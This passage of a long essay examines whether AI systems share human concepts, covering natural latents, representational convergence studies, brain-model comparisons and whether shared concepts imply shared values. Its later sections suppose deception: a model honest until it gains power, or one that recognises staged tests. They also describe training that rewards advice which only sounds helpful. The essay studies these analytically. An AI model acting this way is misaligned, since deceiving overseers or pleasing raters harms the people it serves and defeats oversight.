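Here the bound is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, so the bias very nearly determines which side wins. The bias is also approximately a natural latent, because either batch gives an estimate of it that is usually off by less than 0.02. With only three flips there is no natural latent, because although the bias still explains what the flips have in common, one flip is not enough to work it out.

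### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to a person and an AI system only if both divide the data into the same two parts and make the same predictions about them. Each must also have latents that account for everything the parts have in common. Finally, a natural latent must exist.

A typical pair of variables has no exact natural latent, as *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) notes in relating the two conditions to older definitions of common information. In *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), two people watch a room through cameras in opposite corners. The contents of the room are the obvious candidate for a natural latent, but one per cent of noise is enough to rule out an exact one. The theory therefore depends on approximation, and the theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, as the coin example shows.

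Two minds can differ only slightly in their predictions and still have very different natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a post from the same research programme, gives an example. Suppose that X₁ is a random message of a million bits and X₂ is the output of a cable carrying it. Alice is almost sure that the cable copies the message. Bob is almost sure that it is broken and outputs random bits. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion. By a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, only about 50 bits separate them, very little next to two million bits of data. Yet their natural latents differ by a million bits, because Alice's latent is the whole message, while Bob's is empty since he expects the two ends to have nothing in common.

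Alice and Bob would bet very differently on what comes out of the cable, so it seems odd to call this near-agreement, and the post suggests that the measure may be to blame. A later addition to the post constructs latents that stay similar when the predictions are similar, but the guarantee gets weaker as the number of parts grows. People and AI systems will only ever roughly agree, and in September 2025 a reply under the forum version of *Natural Latents* still conceded that the result isn't robust in that case.

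Choosing the parts is also difficult. One atom of a dog doesn't reveal that it belongs to a dog, and even a whole dog doesn't reliably show what dogs are generally like, because it might have three legs. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* therefore uses large random groups of dogs as the parts, perhaps 1,000 or 10,000 in each, so that each group reveals what dogs are generally like. But forming these groups requires already knowing which animals are dogs. According to the essay, a separate account of clustering removes this circularity. A reader raised a related problem in the comments, that many concepts depend on how parts fit together and leave no trace in any small part. The reply was that this remained an active research topic.

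A person and a language model may not divide the data in the same way. The person sees animals and hears barking, while the model gets a sequence of tokens. The theorem shows that very different minds can share concepts, and under what conditions they would be guaranteed to. Whether people and language models meet those conditions is an empirical question.

### Did language models find our concepts or inherit them?

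Wentworth and Lorell mention the human-interpretable concepts inside neural networks as a sign that convergence is common in practice. The brain recordings might seem to strengthen the case, because brains and transformers work very differently. If two such different learners end up with similar information, perhaps any good learner would.

The main objection is that the concepts of people and language models have a common cause. People write about the world using their concepts, and developers train language models on that writing. Two matching maps of a coast are good evidence of its shape if the explorers surveyed it separately, but almost no evidence if one explorer traced the other's map.

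Natural latents help make the objection precise. If we split a large collection of text in half, a model could work out from either half that a unicorn looks like a horse with a single horn, is magical and is hard to catch. The concept of a unicorn may well be an approximate natural latent over the two halves, even though unicorns don't exist. It is natural over *text*, and the model learned it from a regularity in human writing. The model learns the concept of a dog in the same way and can't check it against real dogs.

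What people write about dogs depends on what dogs are like. Languages have had a long time to drop useless categories, so text may well pass on concepts that any learner would form from experience of the world. But in that case, most of the evidence that these concepts are natural is that people have found them useful. Seeing the same concepts in a language model adds little, because the model didn't arrive at them independently.

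Training on pictures solves only part of the problem, because people mostly photograph things that interest them, at a scale they can see. More independent evidence would have to come from learners whose data depend less on human choices. Animals are one possibility, though they share some of our evolutionary history.

### Two tests of where the match comes from

One way to look for inheritance is to remove human language from the training data. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* did this with the protein models described earlier, which barely fitted the recordings. This rules out the idea that any transformer with enough training on sequences will fit the brain's response to language.

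This result does much less to decide between the natural abstraction hypothesis and inheritance, because both predict it. A protein model's tokens stand for amino acids, so it can't process English, and its data couldn't teach it the concept of a dog, however natural that concept is. A more informative control would be a model that learned about the same everyday world without any human text. The experiment was also small, using three protein models and recordings of six people reading 243 sentences. Those recordings came from the passage-reading data that Hadidi and colleagues later criticised, though the gap between the protein models and the text models is large.

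A finer comparison is between models trained on human text with different dominant languages. In *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used fMRI recordings of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. These were largely the same recordings as in the earlier study of that audiobook. The most important comparison is between LLaMA-2-7B, whose training text was about 90% English, and Baichuan2-7B, whose training text was roughly 55% Chinese. The two models have the same architecture and about the same size. The table shows their scores as a share of the noise ceiling, with two multilingual models for comparison.

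| Model | Training text | English listeners | Chinese listeners | French listeners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Mostly English | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2-7B | Mostly Chinese | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| BLOOM-7B | Many languages | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| XLM-R | Many languages | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The English-dominant model fits English listeners best, and the Chinese-dominant model fits Chinese listeners best. Scanner noise can't explain this reversal, because both models predicted the same recordings. It might explain a low score for one group, since a different institution recorded each of the three languages. The training text is the most likely explanation for the reversal, although the models come from different developers and also differ in data quality and other details.

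This shows that the match depends on which people's writing a model learned from, but it doesn't clearly support inheritance, because the low score could come from a failure to get from the words to the concepts. A model that has read little Chinese will represent a Chinese story badly even if its concepts are universal, just as a person who speaks only English would follow very little of the Chinese audiobook. The multilingual models support this explanation, because they fit all three groups about equally well.

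A better test is whether an encoding model fitted to listeners of one language also works for listeners of another. Such models lost little accuracy in the earlier study, but Guo and colleagues found bigger losses. Their model fitted to English listeners kept 73% of its performance with French listeners and 52% with Chinese listeners. Even 52% suggests that English and Chinese listeners have a good deal in common, although their languages differ on nearly half of the grammatical features in a standard database.

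The differences between languages also varied across the brain. For English-dominant models, the fit fell 2.3 times as steeply with grammatical distance in a frontal area associated with grammar as in a temporal area associated with word meaning. The natural abstraction hypothesis would lead us to expect something like this, since speakers of every language deal with animals, weather and other people, while much of grammar is convention that differs between languages. But each slope is based on only three languages, and the plausible range for the ratio is 1.4 to 3.8. Guo and colleagues also mention more mundane explanations, such as a clearer signal in one area than in the other.

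Both experiments show that a model must learn from human language, preferably the listener's own, to fit the brain's response to language. Neither includes a learner that could have found the concepts without people's help, so they leave open whether different minds would arrive at the same concepts.

### Why inherited concepts may still be useful

The origin of a current AI system's concepts may not matter much to someone trying to understand the system. Suppose a researcher looks for a model's representation of poison to check whether the model detects that a recipe is dangerous. If the model has and uses that representation, the researcher can work with it whether the model learned it from chemistry or from crime novels. AISafety.info argues that if very powerful systems use roughly our concepts, there is no fundamental barrier to understanding what goes on inside them. The argument applies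 equally to inherited concepts, as long as the systems keep them.

Inheritance is in some ways the safer explanation. It requires only that a system learned from human text and still uses what it learned, not a theorem about what all minds must have in common. It also covers concepts that are probably not natural, such as offside in football, which an alien scientist would be unlikely to come up with.

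If an AI system merely inherited human concepts, there is little reason to expect them to last. With further training on simulations, laboratory measurements or its own trial and error, the system could gradually replace them with whatever works better for its new tasks. If human concepts are natural, however, the new data should tend to reinforce them.

### Would more capable systems keep our concepts?

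Physicists have replaced their own concepts. In Newton's theory, gravity is a force that pulls the Earth towards the Sun. In general relativity there is no such force, and the Earth follows the straightest possible path through curved spacetime. Someone who knew only Newton's theory and looked for a gravitational force among a relativist's concepts might wrongly conclude that the relativist couldn't explain why planets orbit.

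Wentworth and Lorell think natural latents can explain why so much of the old theory survived. An astronomer can work out the strength of the Sun's pull from the Earth's motion in either of two years. The strength of the pull is therefore approximately a natural latent over those two years, and any later theory that fully accounts for what the years have in common must contain enough information to recover it. Scientists who build their theories on natural latents can expect those concepts to translate into theories that nobody has thought of yet.

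The guarantee applies only where the two theories make the same predictions, but a better theory improves on the old one by predicting something different somewhere. Newton's theory gets the slow rotation of Mercury's orbit wrong by 43 arcseconds a century, and physicists needed the new concepts for cases like this. Similarly, a more capable AI system will disagree with people about some things and be right. The theorem helps least with those disagreements, which people would most want explained.

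The guarantee also holds in only one direction. We can recover the strength of the Sun's pull from general relativity, but not the curvature of spacetime from Newton's concepts. Similarly, an AI system could contain everything needed to reconstruct our concepts and still do much of its reasoning with concepts we lack.

Even if a translation exists, it may be hard to find. The theorem puts no limit on how complicated the translation might be. The positions of all the atoms in a room determine whether there is a dog in it, but a list of those positions would be useless to someone looking for the dog. Wentworth and Lorell say that natural latents make translation possible in principle, but that people still have to do the hard work of finding which words go with which latents.

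The Pythia models described earlier kept improving at word prediction after their fit to the language network levelled off, which may be an early sign of drift away from humanlike representations. But the fit may also have levelled off because the models had already learned everything the recordings could detect. AISafety.info acknowledges that there are no data on systems far beyond human ability, and that the theory of natural abstractions still lacks a good technical definition and is too undeveloped to make up for the missing data.

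A weaker version of the hypothesis would still hold if AI systems' concepts drifted somewhat from ours. There may be several good ways to divide a given part of the world into concepts, but few enough that a capable learner would pick up most of them, including ours. Physicists who know general relativity still use Newton's concept of gravitational force to plan most spacecraft trajectories, because it is simpler and accurate enough. A more capable AI system might likewise keep human concepts alongside its own, if only because it has to predict and talk to people who use them.

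## Are neural networks and brains converging on one representation?

The theory of natural latents concerns what different minds would share under ideal conditions. The Platonic representation hypothesis is a related but more empirical claim that neural networks converge on one shared statistical representation of reality as they grow more capable. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) takes the name from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. According to the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and a network that learns from enough of them recovers something about the objects. If brains do the same, the similarity between brains and language models would be one case of a general trend and would not depend on a shared training goal.

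### Three pressures towards one representation

Huh and colleagues propose three reasons for convergence. One is the number of tasks a network has to perform. A network that only has to tell day from night can rely on brightness, and many different representations would work. Far fewer would work if it also had to recognise faces, judge distances and name animals.

Greater capacity could also make networks converge. If one representation is best for a given kind of training, two small networks may be unable to express it and end up with different approximations of it, while two large networks can both reach it.

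The third reason is that deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues think this tendency gets stronger with size. It could therefore lead large networks to similar representations, even though they can fit the same data in many more ways than small networks can.

These arguments suggest that the set of good representations shrinks, but not that only one remains. The capacity argument assumes a single best representation from the start. Huh and colleagues also limit the claim to systems that do many things, so they wouldn't expect a program that predicts protein structures to converge with one that keeps a car in its lane. They add that AI researchers often aim for humanlike performance, which could produce humanlike representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

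### A proof for an idealised world

Huh and colleagues can prove convergence in a simplified world where reality is a sequence of separate events. A learner sees pairs of observations and has to tell pairs that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. It gives each observation an embedding, and the best possible embeddings satisfy

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

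The left side is the inner product of two embeddings, a measure of their similarity. The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information of a and b, which compares how often they occur together with how often they would by chance. Suppose dogs and leashes each turn up 1% of the time. If they were independent, they would occur together 0.01% of the time. If they occur together 0.2% of the time, 20 times as often, their pointwise mutual information is log 20, or about 3.0. For two things that occur together a tenth as often as they would by chance, it is about −2.3.

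Suppose one learner sees only photographs and another sees only words. If each event produces exactly one photograph and one word, and no two events share a photograph or a word, then photographs of dogs and leashes occur together exactly as often as the words "dog" and "leash" do. The right side of the equation is therefore the same for both learners, apart from the constant, so they learn the same pattern of similarities.

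Real data don't have this one-to-one match. Thousands of photographs fit the word "dog", and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example that Huh and colleagues credit to a reviewer. Words also occur together for different reasons than things do. Writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow, though nearly every photograph of a ripe one shows it.

The proof also assumes unlimited data, training that finds the best solution, and a learner that contrasts pairs, which is not how developers usually train language models. Huh and colleagues present the result as one candidate for the endpoint of convergence. They expect that when two sources carry different information, the similarity will stop rising at a limit set by what the sources have in common.

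"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" reports an encouraging result with colours. Embeddings based on which colours occur near each other in photographs had roughly the same layout as embeddings from language models, and both resembled the way people perceive colours.

### Counting shared neighbours

To look for convergence in real networks, Huh and colleagues gave images to vision models and the images' captions to language models. They compared the two with mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each item, they found the k other items with the most similar embeddings in each model, then worked out what share of the two lists matched:

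overlap = average over all items i of |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

where A(i) and B(i) are the two models' lists of neighbours for item i. Here is an invented example with five captioned photographs and k = 2.

| Item | Nearest two in the vision model | Nearest two in the language model | Share in common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 1 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | dog, cat | 1 |
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, sofa | 0.5 |
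| Sofa | chair, dog | chair, cat | 0.5 |
| Chair | sofa, dog | sofa, cat | 0.5 |

The overlap is 3.5 / 5, or 0.7. This is only 0.2 above chance, because each item has just four possible neighbours and two random lists would share half their entries on average. With n items, the chance level is k / (n − 1).

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and k = 10 nearest neighbours, so the overlap expected by chance was about 0.01. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks were more similar to one another.

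The level of the scores is much less striking than the trend. The overlap between language and vision models reached only 0.16, which is about 16 times chance but far below the maximum of 1. Even the best-matched models agreed on fewer than two neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some of the apparent convergence is an artefact of model size. Neighbour overlap is a local measure because it considers only the few items nearest to each item. Global measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the similarities between all pairs of items. CKA centres each model's table of similarities, treats it as one long list of numbers, and computes the cosine of the angle between the two models'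 lists.

Even unrelated models get a CKA score well above zero when their embeddings have many dimensions relative to the number of items, and larger models' embeddings tend to have more dimensions. Researchers also don't know in advance which layers of two models correspond, so they usually try every pair and report the best score, which tends to be higher by chance when the models have more layers.

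Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that images no longer had the right ones, and repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. Many such shuffles show how high a score can get by accident. They took the level c that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed and computed

calibrated score = (score − c) / (1 − c)

with negative results set to zero. Suppose a small model scores 0.40 and its c is 0.20, while a large model scores 0.50 and its c is 0.35. The calibrated scores are 0.25 and 0.23, so the large model's advantage has gone.

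They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that concentrates on very close items showed no agreement after calibration, which suggests that the models share the same neighbours for each item but not the same distances between them.

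Gröger and colleagues therefore propose that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods. They call this the "Aristotelian" hypothesis and describe it as a refinement of the Platonic one. Some of the global trend remains, though it is weaker, with a correlation of 0.45 rather than 0.86.

### Neighbours in a larger crowd

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, April 2026) questioned whether vision and language models share even their neighbourhoods in any detail. A collection of 1,024 assorted images may include only a few vehicles, so two models can agree on a car's nearest neighbours simply because there are few alternatives. In a collection of millions, the vision model's nearest match can be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car, so the models disagree even though both matches are sensible.

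For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the overlap between an item's 10 nearest neighbours in each model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. When the researchers set the neighbourhood to 1% of the collection instead, the overlap between vision and language models stayed stable as the collection grew. But 1% of 15 million is 150,000 images, so overlap at that scale reflects agreement about broad categories.

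Short captions leave out much of an image, which might explain the mismatch. In another experiment, longer captions reduced it, but the benefit levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Even then, the similarity between vision and language models, measured by representational similarity analysis, was only 51% to 58% of the similarity between two vision models.

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the trend had continued in newer language models. Models that outscored the original study's strongest model on tests of knowledge and reasoning matched DINOv2 less closely than the old trend predicted. The trend partly continued on older tests of text prediction and common sense, though recent models are close to the maximum on some of these. The researchers kept the vision models fixed, so the trend might resume if vision models improved too.

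### Which items are related, and how far apart?

Gröger and colleagues compared neighbour overlap, which is local and ignores distances, with CKA, which is global and depends on them. Their comparison therefore changed both locality and the use of distances at once. In September 2026, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two with a global measure that, like neighbour overlap, ignores distances.

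They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items, directly or through one another. A tree over n items has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. In the five-photograph example, both trees link dog to wolf, dog to cat and sofa to chair. Suppose the fourth link joins dog to chair in the vision model's tree and cat to sofa in the language model's. The trees then share three of their four links, for a score of 0.75.

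In the same 204 pairs of models, tree overlap was always above chance and generally rose with model size. It also ranked the pairs almost exactly as neighbour overlap did (a rank correlation of 0.968). You and colleagues then made the test stricter by giving each shared link a weight of

w = e^(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / t)

where d₁ and d₂ are its lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and t is the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link counts for 0.91 at t = 1, for 0.39 at t = 0.1 and for almost nothing at t = 0.01. At these tolerances, the average tree overlap fell to 83%, 35% and 6% of its original value, and neighbour overlap fell almost in parallel.

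Some drop in the scores was inevitable because the weights can only lower them. The stronger evidence is that the scores also rose less with model size as the tolerance shrank. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, and much less on the distances between them.

### The October reanalysis

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that earlier studies reached different conclusions largely because they measured different things. If two models have the same distances between inputs, they must also have the same neighbours and trees, but models can have the same neighbours and different distances. The proof by Huh and colleagues is about distances, while their main evidence is about neighbours, and sharing neighbours is a much weaker form of similarity.

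Shi and colleagues also found that tree overlap is less global than it seems. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links that the vision and language models shared. In the five-photograph example, all the shared links are of this kind, and the trees differ only in the link that joins the two groups. The remaining links in the real models matched more often than chance, but the matching did not clearly increase with model size. The evidence for global convergence from You and colleagues is therefore mostly evidence of local convergence.

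The result for CKA is also less secure. As in the example with scores of 0.40 and 0.50, calibration can cancel a trend if the chance level rises faster than the score, and searching for the best pair of layers makes this more likely. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correlation between CKA and model size was 0.68 before calibration and −0.85 after. In the Pythia family it hardly changed, from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance, calibration did not reverse the trend in any of the four families they tested. The trend that Gröger and colleagues removed may therefore have been partly real, and global convergence remains an open question.

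The reanalysis doesn't establish global convergence, though. LLaMA-1 and one other family had only three sizes each, too few to rule out chance. The trends also depended on capping extreme values in the embeddings, as Huh and colleagues had done before comparing models. Without that step, in the middle layers of the BLOOMZ family, the correlation between model size and CKA went from 0.70 to −1.00, and the correlation between size and neighbour overlap went from 0.84 to −0.92. So even the neighbour trend, which Gröger and colleagues had found robust, can reverse because of how the embeddings are prepared.

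Shi and colleagues attribute the low scores on large collections at least partly to a change of scale, since matching ten neighbours among millions requires finer distinctions than matching ten among a thousand. In their data, each doubling of the collection cut the overlap between vision and language models by about a third, compared with about 14% for two vision models and about 1% for copies of one language model trained from different random starting points. The finer test therefore mainly lowers scores for models that don't share the fine detail, which supports Koepke and colleagues' conclusion.

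The mismatch between the models is more than a difference of scale. Shi and colleagues tested whether the models rank all the distances in the same order and only stretch them differently, by fitting a flexible curve to the relationship between the two sets of distances. The curve explained almost nothing beyond what a straight line did.

### Shared attributes instead of a shared map

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer a reason why neighbours match better between models than distances do. They think an embedding is roughly a sum of directions that stand for attributes, which for a wolf might be "animal", "furry" and "wild". Two models that assign the same attributes will both place wolves near dogs, but if one gives more weight to "furry" and the other to "wild", the distances will differ.

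They tested this with sparse autoencoders, and the features often matched better across models than the original embeddings did. Common words also matched better than rare ones. The mismatch seemed to shrink with the square root of a word's frequency, as estimation errors usually do, so a word four times as common would have about half the error. On this account, models share a list of which things have which attributes, a more specific target than "reality". We would also expect models to agree less about things that are rare in the training data.

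### Do the same pressures improve the fit to brains?

Huh and colleagues discuss brains only briefly, suggesting that brains and networks face the same problem of extracting structure from images, text and sound. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*. If greater capability, more tasks and more kinds of data push models towards a representation that the brain shares, each should also improve a model's fit to the brain. They compared these predictions with 25 fMRI studies published between 2023 and 2025.

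The evidence on model size is mixed. Antonello and colleagues found that the fit to brain data improves with the logarithm of model size, and two other studies also found that larger models fit better. But when Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones that had equally long embeddings, the advantage of the larger models shrank or even reversed. This agrees with the Pythia experiment described earlier, in which larger models did no better in a like-for-like comparison. Hosseini and colleagues looked at the amount of training data and found that models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child hears, fit almost as well as models trained on billions.

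The evidence that training on more tasks makes models more similar to brains is no stronger. One study of 25 models found that training on many kinds of instructions improved the fit to brain data by 6% on average, but another found no significant benefit among models of equal size. A third found that fine-tuning on moral reasoning or on brain recordings didn't consistently help.

The review found the most support for training on several kinds of data. Models that learned from both images and text usually fitted the brain better than models that learned from one of them. Many of these experiments showed people pictures or films, however, so a text-only model lacked relevant information from the start. (In one of them, the advantage appeared in language and social areas and not in visual ones, which is harder to explain this way.)

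López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the studies generally support the hypothesis, though not uniformly. They judged whether each study agreed with each prediction but did not combine the effect sizes, and the studies differ in their stimuli, brain areas and methods. Of the 25 studies, 22 used encoding models, so those 22 share the weaknesses of brain scores. The feature account described earlier could also explain the improvements without assuming a common endpoint.

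### People looking at pictures, models reading captions

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, ran a much larger comparison with a single method. They compared fMRI recordings of four people, who had each looked at thousands of photographs, with 594 vision models given the same photographs and 36 language models given captions. Models that did better on standard benchmarks tended to be more similar to the brain, as measured by CKA. The correlation was 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models.

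The correlation of 0.89 means that language models with higher benchmark performance also tend to be more similar to the brain. It doesn't measure how similar they are, so every model's similarity could still be low. The 36 models also aren't independent, since many belong to a few families such as Llama and Qwen. Model size may explain part of the correlation, because larger models tend to do better on benchmarks, and Gröger and colleagues showed that CKA can rise with size alone. The effect of size on CKA weakens as the number of items grows, so it may be small with this many photographs.

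Shen and colleagues also followed models through training. In the Pythia models, similarity to the brain levelled off after about 10% of the training text, when benchmark scores had reached only about half their final level. The researchers suggest that brainlike representations may be a necessary step toward higher capability. As in the earlier Pythia experiment, the fact that the similarity came first isn't enough to show that it was necessary, because a model learns many things early.

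If a language model represents two captions similarly when people's brains respond similarly to the corresponding photographs, the model has learned something from text about how visible things relate. Shared wording can't explain the match, because the people saw no captions and the models saw no photographs.

But people wrote the captions, looking at each photograph and choosing what to mention. "A man riding a wave" mentions what a person would notice and omits the foam and the colour of the sky. The writer has already divided the scene into human concepts before the model receives the caption. The model still has to represent how surfing relates to swimming, but it doesn't have to detect that the scene contains a surfer.

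The recordings also cover only what a photograph can show, so they provide no evidence about concepts such as a promise or a debt. They do not test whether a model draws the same inferences from "dog" as a person does. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that passive viewing gives limited insight into language and abstract reasoning.

### What is the shared representation about?

Even a perfect match would leave a philosophical problem, because two systems can share a structure and still represent different things. One system might arrange the months of the year in a circle, and another might do the same with the hours on a clock face. If a researcher pairs January with one o'clock, February with two o'clock and so on, the neighbours and distances match exactly, even though one system represents months and the other hours.

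*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) makes the general point with an older puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a certain brain state occurs whenever a person sees a dog, and also when the person mistakes a horse for a dog in bad light. We would like to say that the state represents dogs and that the second case is an error. But if the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents "dog, or horse in bad light", and there was no error. Similarly, measures of alignment show that two systems respond to a set of items in a similar pattern, but not what either system's states stand for.

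One influential answer is that a state's content depends on its function, meaning what the rest of the system uses it for. Some versions of this view require the function to come from evolution, which would exclude AI systems. Landau and Keren prefer the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version, in which the function can also come from learning from feedback. Under either version, researchers would need to test how a system uses its states, as the first section described.

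This objection is right about the limits of geometry, but it applies to brains as much as to AI. Philosophers haven't agreed on what fixes the content of human thoughts, but nobody concludes from this that people can't think about dogs. The experiments on vision and language also pair photographs with their captions, which gives some reason, though not a conclusive one, to think that matching states concern the same things.

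*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects instead to the supposed endpoint, arguing that representations can't converge on a statistical model of reality, in Huh and colleagues' sense, because such a model is not itself a representation. This seems to be mostly a problem of wording, because although many representations could encode the same statistics, Huh and colleagues' proof identifies one pattern of similarities that the learners would share. But the objection does show that "converging on reality" has no clear meaning until someone specifies such a pattern.

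Landau and Keren also describe a more modest interpretation, in which models converge on the statistics of whatever produces their data. Language and vision models would agree on broad categories because people write about and photograph many of the same things. This interpretation doesn't depend on how every capable mind must represent the world, and it fits the coarse agreement that Koepke and colleagues found. It also gives a reason to expect less agreement where the data differ, as with pain and hunger, which children learn about by feeling them and language models learn about from what people have written.

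## Would shared concepts bring shared values?

Premise 5 of the argument goes from human concepts to human values. Suppose that language models do have human concepts, including honesty, cruelty and fairness. Someone who infers that they also share human values is making four claims at once:

1. The model represents what people value.
2. It does so in human categories, such as honesty and fairness.
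3. It prefers the things that people value.
4. It acts on those preferences reliably.

A model can predict people's value judgments without having the concepts behind them. For example, it might predict which insurance decisions customers will call unfair from the length of the letter and the size of the payout, without having the concept of fairness. People can also have a preference without acting on it, as when a smoker keeps failing to quit. Here, saying that an AI system "prefers" an outcome means only that it tends to steer towards that outcome in many situations, including ones where nobody asked for it. The word doesn't imply that the system has feelings.

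Brain scores, similarity measures and sorting tasks are evidence about knowledge and human categories, and hardly at all about preference or conduct.

### The trickster who understands honesty

A confidence trickster who sells worthless investments to pensioners may understand honesty better than most people do, because the fraud depends on that understanding. The trickster knows that a true statement can still mislead, can tell which customers will read the small print, and can predict how betrayed the customers will feel. A psychologist who asked the trickster to sort actions into honest and dishonest ones would find nothing unusual. A neuroscientist who compared the trickster's brain response to the word "honesty" with other people's might not either.

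Behaviour is better evidence of what someone prefers, but a patient trickster may deal honestly for years to build a reputation. Suppose an employer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new accountant is a trickster. If a trickster would behave perfectly in the first year, then a year of perfect behaviour should leave the employer's estimate at 10%.

An essay in Scientific American applies the same reasoning to language models. A model that tells people the truth and a model that tells them the truth until it gains power over them will have identical records up to that point. The essay concludes that no research can establish in advance whether a model will misbehave. This conclusion is too strong, because any prediction has to go beyond past data, and researchers have evidence besides a model's record. They can stage situations in which the model seems to have power, and they can examine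 its internal states. A model might recognise the staging, and the internal states are hard to interpret, but both kinds of evidence can still change how likely each explanation is.

### Predicting everyone's values

Next-token training rewards accurate prediction of whatever people write, including scam emails and dictators' speeches. Suppose that in some context 60% of writers continue "Eating meat is" with "fine" and 40% with "wrong". A model that gives the two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average penalty of

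−(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 0.4) ≈ 0.67

A model that gave the majority answer, "fine", a probability of 0.99 and "wrong" 0.01 would have an average loss of about 1.85, so training discourages such one-sided predictions. The best probabilities change if the earlier text shows that the writer is a cattle farmer or an animal rights activist, so it helps to represent who is writing and what that person values. A good predictor has to represent many value systems, but the task doesn't require it to adopt any of them.

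Surveys of models' opinions are consistent with this. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus et al., 2023) gave a model questions from international opinion polls. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When told to answer as someone from a particular country would, the model gave answers closer to that country's, though they sometimes reflected stereotypes. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) compared models with different groups of Americans and found that training on human feedback had moved the models' answers towards those of liberal, well-educated and better-off people.

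The models in both studies are now old. The shift between countries is evidence of knowledge, since the model could represent several populations' opinions, some of them crudely. The default answers show only how a model responds to a questionnaire, which is a narrow kind of behavior. They also raise a problem for premise 5, because people disagree about values, and a model that matches one group's answers will differ from another group's.

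### The case for alignment by default

Wentworth argued in *Alignment By Default* (2020) that AI systems might end up with human values without any special technique. A computer simulation of every molecule in a group of people would contain all the information about their values, but nobody could easily say which part of the simulation the values were. Trees would be just as hard to pick out in a molecular simulation of a forest. Yet real neural networks often have a simple representation of trees, such as one unit or one direction that responds to them. Wentworth explains this by saying that "tree" is a natural abstraction. People have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns, so Wentworth gave a 70% chance that many systems trained to predict would develop a simple representation of human values too.

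The essay then considers how a system might come to pursue those values. Developers can train it on feedback, but feedback only approximates what people want. For example, raters scoring medical advice might mean to reward advice that helps patients but actually reward advice that sounds helpful to them. With plentiful, precise ratings, a system can learn to please the raters. If the ratings are noisy, they fit both explanations, that they reward helpful advice or advice that sounds helpful, about equally well. The system may then rely on whichever concept it already represents, which could be what is good for people.

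So sloppy data might help. The data would have to be good enough to indicate human values but too poor to reveal the raters' quirks, and Wentworth concedes that this middle ground may not exist. Even if the simple representation exists, he gives this step only a 10–20% chance. Multiplying by the 70% chance that it exists gives 7–14%, which matches his overall estimate of about 10%, and he halves that for the long term. He thinks the most likely failure is that developers will keep whichever systems *seem* to do what people want, and so select for looking good. If the plan did work, the result would be close to ideal, because a system that pursued people's actual values could help design its successors without passing on an error that grew each time.

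In the best-known optimistic argument, then, shared knowledge is fairly likely and shared preferences are quite doubtful. Wentworth later distinguished values from the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people. Two residents who disagree about whether to cut down a wood to build houses still need shared concepts of woods and houses to have the argument. Wentworth thought it at least 85% likely that the things people care about are natural abstractions, and said that the original 70% estimate had been about these. Wentworth was less certain that values themselves are natural abstractions, mainly because they differ so much between cultures.

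Beren Millidge, another alignment researcher, is more hopeful because of a theory about where people's values come from. In a comfortable life, innate drives such as hunger settle few decisions. Millidge thinks people make the rest using ideas about what a person should do, which they learn from their culture, mostly through language. Praise and blame link these ideas to reward, and the link spreads to other ideas that people mention alongside them. This would explain why logically unrelated political opinions cluster together, and why a book or a conversation can change someone's values.

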